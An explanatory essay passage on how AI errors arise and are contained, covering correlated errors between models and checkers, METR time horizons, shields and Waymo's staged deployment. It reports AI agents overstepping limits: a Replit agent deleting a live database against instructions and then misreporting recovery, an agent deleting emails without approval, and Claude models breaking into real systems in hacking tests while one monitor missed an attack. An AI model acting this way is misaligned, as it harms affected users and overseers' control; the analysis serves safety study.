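The evidence for this forecast is fairly thin. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the danger falls. If a better model cuts the squared bias in the power-line example from 100 to 10 and the variance from 100 to 40, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, and they believe that the models' training objectives matched those tasks well. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a better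 model would pursue the faulty reward more accurately. They recommend more research on that problem.

Random errors are also less likely to cause some kinds of harm than others. A single bad command can burn out a power line, but seizing control of a power grid would take many steps toward the same goal, and random errors rarely combine that way.

### Mistakes that repeat exactly

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents, whereas Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knew. If the grid agent's records wrongly list a weak line as sound, the agent will overload that line in every one of 30 runs. The variance is zero, so the error counts as pure bias. But the agent has no bad goal, and the error is a clear mistake under Google DeepMind's definition.

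Misaligned behavior can also be erratic, as when an agent knows the power line is weak but overloads it in one run out of ten because cheap electricity scores well.

An AI can behave erratically whether or not it has the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3 gave varying guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday because it lacked that information. But if an agent handles a refund correctly in three runs and wrongly in two, with the same policy and customer record each time, it probably had the information it needed and used it inconsistently. Any resulting harm would probably have an intrinsic reason, and so count as misalignment under Google DeepMind's broad definition.

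Benchmark designers usually put everything an agent needs within its reach, because otherwise the task would be unfair. These experiments therefore mostly measure lack of capability and provide little evidence about harm from missing context. More capability helps with missing context only if the agent notices that something may be missing and looks for it. For example, an AI that is better at jokes would still tell one to a user at a funeral if it never asked where the user was.

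### When the checker makes the same error

Engineers often deal with an unreliable part by adding a second one. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous outputs, and their errors are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000. But if the second check misses 60% of what the first one missed, both will miss 60 in 10,000, which is not much better than the 100 that one check alone would miss. At the rates in the earlier example, an independent second check that catches 99% of flaws would let one through about every 270 years, while this one would let one through every four or five years.

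Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% that random choice would produce. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

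Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. So as models improve, a second model may catch a smaller share of the first one's errors, although there are fewer to catch.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues found is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong. It differs from the 60% in the example of the two checks, and doesn't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Suppose a checking model answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the first model's. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will miss 30% of the first model's errors, because different wrong answers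 still set off the alarm.

Kim and colleagues found that a model that judged other models by its own answers overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted the errors it shared with them. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Adding more models does not necessarily reduce mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

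A different kind of check, such as a temperature sensor on the power line, is more useful against an error that many models share, because it was not trained on the same text.

### From 27 hours to 23 minutes

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

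A 50% success rate is impressive on tasks that take a person several days, but it is too low for running a power station. We can make a rough estimate of the horizon at higher success rates by assuming that a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this pattern in 2025 and compared it to the half-life of a radioactive substance. If the model's 50% horizon is 27 hours, its chance of completing *t* hours is 0.5 to the power of *t*/27. Its horizon is then about 23 minutes for 99% success and a little over two minutes for 99.9%.

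METR's data only roughly fit the assumption of a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, the horizon for 80% success would be about a third as long as the horizon for 50% success, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, found it was about a fifth as long. Extending the type of curve METR uses, with the one-fifth ratio, gives a horizon of about 8 minutes for 99% success.

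If the failure rate were constant, success on a task of a given length would also depend only on chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, and if each attempt had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. Much of GPT-5's failure therefore depends on the task. Someone who knew in advance which tasks the model could reliably complete could trust it with work far longer than 23 minutes.

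The measurements are also least informative for tasks this short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Both the 8-minute and the 23-minute estimate fall in that range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 23 minutes into anything from 10 to 53. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it.

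Models may fail more often on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

However, the trend favours Google DeepMind's remedy. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, models would need about six doublings, or less than two years, to complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time. With a constant failure rate, reaching 99.9% would take about another year, as would each further tenfold reduction in failures. Greater capability could therefore make agents dependable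 at many jobs fairly soon, but meeting the strictest safety standards would take many years.

Those standards concern disasters, though, and most failed programming tasks only leave behind a program that does not work. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a constant failure rate, an agent would fail about once in every 39 hours' worth of human work. Without any other safeguard, it would meet the aviation target, counted in hours of human work, only if no more than one in about 26 million of its failures were catastrophic. METR's success rates cannot show whether the true share is that low, because METR counts a task as failed whether the agent gives up or deletes the database.

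## What deployed systems show about checks, staged release and accidents

Operators of deployed systems have to find out what damage a failure did, so their records are better evidence of how errors lead to accidents, and which safeguards prevent those accidents, than benchmarks that may only record whether a task failed. For years, companies have used shields and staged deployment, two of the remedies that Shah and colleagues recommend.

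### The cooling system

A shield checks every action that an AI proposes and lets through only those it can verify as safe. Shah and colleagues' example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built an AI that recommended settings, which the operators applied themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a later version that controls the equipment directly. It works in a five-minute cycle:

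1. The AI reads thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence. From the rest, it picks those that use the least energy while staying within safety limits set by the operators.
4. It sends these actions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

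The local check is independent of the AI's own check, so the local limits can still block a setting that the neural networks wrongly predict is safe. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and ordinary rule-based automation then takes over.

Google gave up some energy savings for safety by restricting the AI to a narrower range of settings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. DeepMind later tried similar controllers at two commercial sites with the equipment maker Trane. Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that these saved about 9% and 13% of the energy, and listed staying within the constraints as one of the difficulties.

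All of this requires someone to define "unsafe" in advance. Dalal (2018) designed a safety layer for industrial control that corrects unsafe actions instead of rejecting them, but the constraints are still part of the problem description. An engineer can write down a temperature limit, but listing every way to do harm with a company's files is much harder. The same command may clear a test database or destroy a live one. A shield that checks only the command can't distinguish these cases, and finding out which database is live may require the information the agent lacked.

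Developers can avoid this problem by requiring human approval for every deletion. That rule is easy to enforce, but it delays much harmless work. They can instead have a second model judge each action, but that model may share the first one's errors.

### Waymo's safety record

Shah and colleagues use self-driving cars as their example of staged deployment. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes involving any reported injury.

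The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, distracted or in old cars. Waymo weights the human figures towards the districts where its own cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note the cars drive only on pre-mapped roads.

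These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average local driver on those streets. It is less certain how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap, since a study with the insurer Swiss Re found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for recent models with human drivers.

Evidence about deaths takes much longer to collect. If a system has the same probability *p* of failing in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

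In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Waymo has driven almost that far, but it has not passed this test. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That death counts in the test because the human rate also includes deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

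### School buses, floods and closed lanes

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use and that the system stays the same, but Waymo's software keeps changing. A release dated 20 August 2025 had a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With it, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in the way and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

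Waymo described the fault in a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The company released the software broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 citations. The millions of miles driven earlier could not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only with the new software.

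The fix seems to have been incomplete. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining it in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026.

Another fault appeared on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day, while it worked on a permanent remedy. These restrictions match Google DeepMind's advice to keep AI out of dangerous settings. But the incident isn't clearly a mistake by Google DeepMind's definition,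 because the car had the information about the water and used it badly, which is an intrinsic reason for the failure.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported that Waymo also recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, after more than a dozen incidents in which they drove into freeway construction zones. In November California barred the cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said that three had entered restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was controlling traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the department as calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

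Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault. Unlike a careless human driver, who endangers the people near one car, a faulty release can put the same error into thousands of cars within weeks.

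### Learning from failures

Shah and colleagues use the term "observe and mitigate" for releasing a technology in stages and fixing the harms that appear. They consider this approach insufficient for severe harm, yet they also propose staged deployment as a way of ruling out severe harm from mistakes. Staged deployment also depends on observing failures.

The best reply is that early stages reveal faults while they do little damage. A system that will eventually run a national power grid could start with the supply to one factory, where an overloaded line would stop production for an afternoon. The developer would then fix the fault before it caused a large blackout. Shah and colleagues would also make the system highly robust before any release. Waymo's experience partly supports their approach, since the company found the school-bus fault before it caused a collision.

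But early stages help only if they expose the faults that matter later. Driving on surface streets could not show how Waymo's cars would handle a closed freeway lane. The problem appeared after the cars moved to freeways, and Waymo could still fix it because no single failure was catastrophic. If one action at a new stage can cause severe harm, the first failure there may already be too serious. Staged deployment therefore gives the most assurance when the stakes rise in small steps and the work stays much the same. It gives much less assurance about a first deployment in military command, for example.

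### Deleted databases and emails

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he did.

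The agent broke the instruction it had been given, so the deletion had an intrinsic reason and counts as misalignment in Google DeepMind's broad sense. Its false statement about recovery may have been an ordinary error. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence.

Replit had omitted a basic safeguard by letting an agent that was still developing the application write to the live database. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed only test data, regardless of why the agent issued it.

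An accident in February 2026 comes closer to a true mistake. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program condensed the conversation to save space, and by her account it lost the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer.

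When the deletions began, the agent apparently no longer had the instruction, so it did not know that she objected. Deletions after she told it to stop fit the definition less well. If the AI system includes the code that condensed the conversation, the system had the information and discarded it. Software that blocked every deletion until she clicked a button would have prevented the accident, because the requirement would not have depended on the agent's memory. Her small test was a sensible first stage, but it could not reveal a fault that appears only in a large inbox.

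### Break-ins during security tests

The best-documented agent accidents of 2026 happened when Anthropic tested how well its Claude models could hack. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

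Four models broke into real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

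At first Anthropic came close to calling these accidents mistakes. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case, blamed how the tests were set up and run more than the models' alignment. It argued that the false briefing had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to believe that the real systems were simulated.

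Anthropic changed its view in September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged the behaviour misaligned and said the company had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Investigators had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

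The investigators also restarted the incident from various points and added hints that the environment was real. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

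The false briefing and the open connection were extrinsic causes because they came from outside the model, while its habit of explaining away evidence was intrinsic. The experiment with fresh copies suggests a practical test for Google DeepMind's definition. If another copy of the same model can recognise a danger from the same evidence, the system could in principle have predicted it. By that test, Mythos 5's attack was misalignment, even though the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

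Ordinary safety engineering could still have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes none would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. It also missed chances to check the connections beforehand, monitor the tests as they ran, and tell the models which targets were allowed. The remedies for mistakes can therefore stop some misaligned behaviour too, at least when the model isn't trying to defeat them.

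Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it access this time, which makes it harder to blame everything on the set-up.

The break-ins also provided a test of shields for open-ended work. The models had run without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, so the company checked what those would have done in the three main incidents. Its filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and the filters that stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Another monitor, designed to review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on that reasoning and wrongly classified the surroundings as simulated, an error that a temperature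 limit cannot make.

### Rare conditions and severe harm

Waymo has to report its crashes to the regulator and knows how many miles its cars have driven, so anyone can calculate a crash rate. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, which favour striking failures, and do not record how often people used the systems without trouble. The share of their entries that describe unintentional harm therefore does not measure how often AI causes it.

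Many accidents may also go unnoticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the Opus 4.6 incident. A wider search of 481 million records then found no further cases of similar severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, a tiny fraction of those records, but few of the other runs had offered the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated similar conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models may behave differently outside a simulation, but the contrast shows that a model with a low overall accident rate can still have a high rate under rare conditions.

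Evidence about severe harm builds up slowly, as it has for nuclear war. An AI that runs one country's power grid produces only one year of operating data each year, so ten years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual risk is below about 26%. Near misses could improve that estimate, but only if severe accidents begin with the same faults as minor ones.
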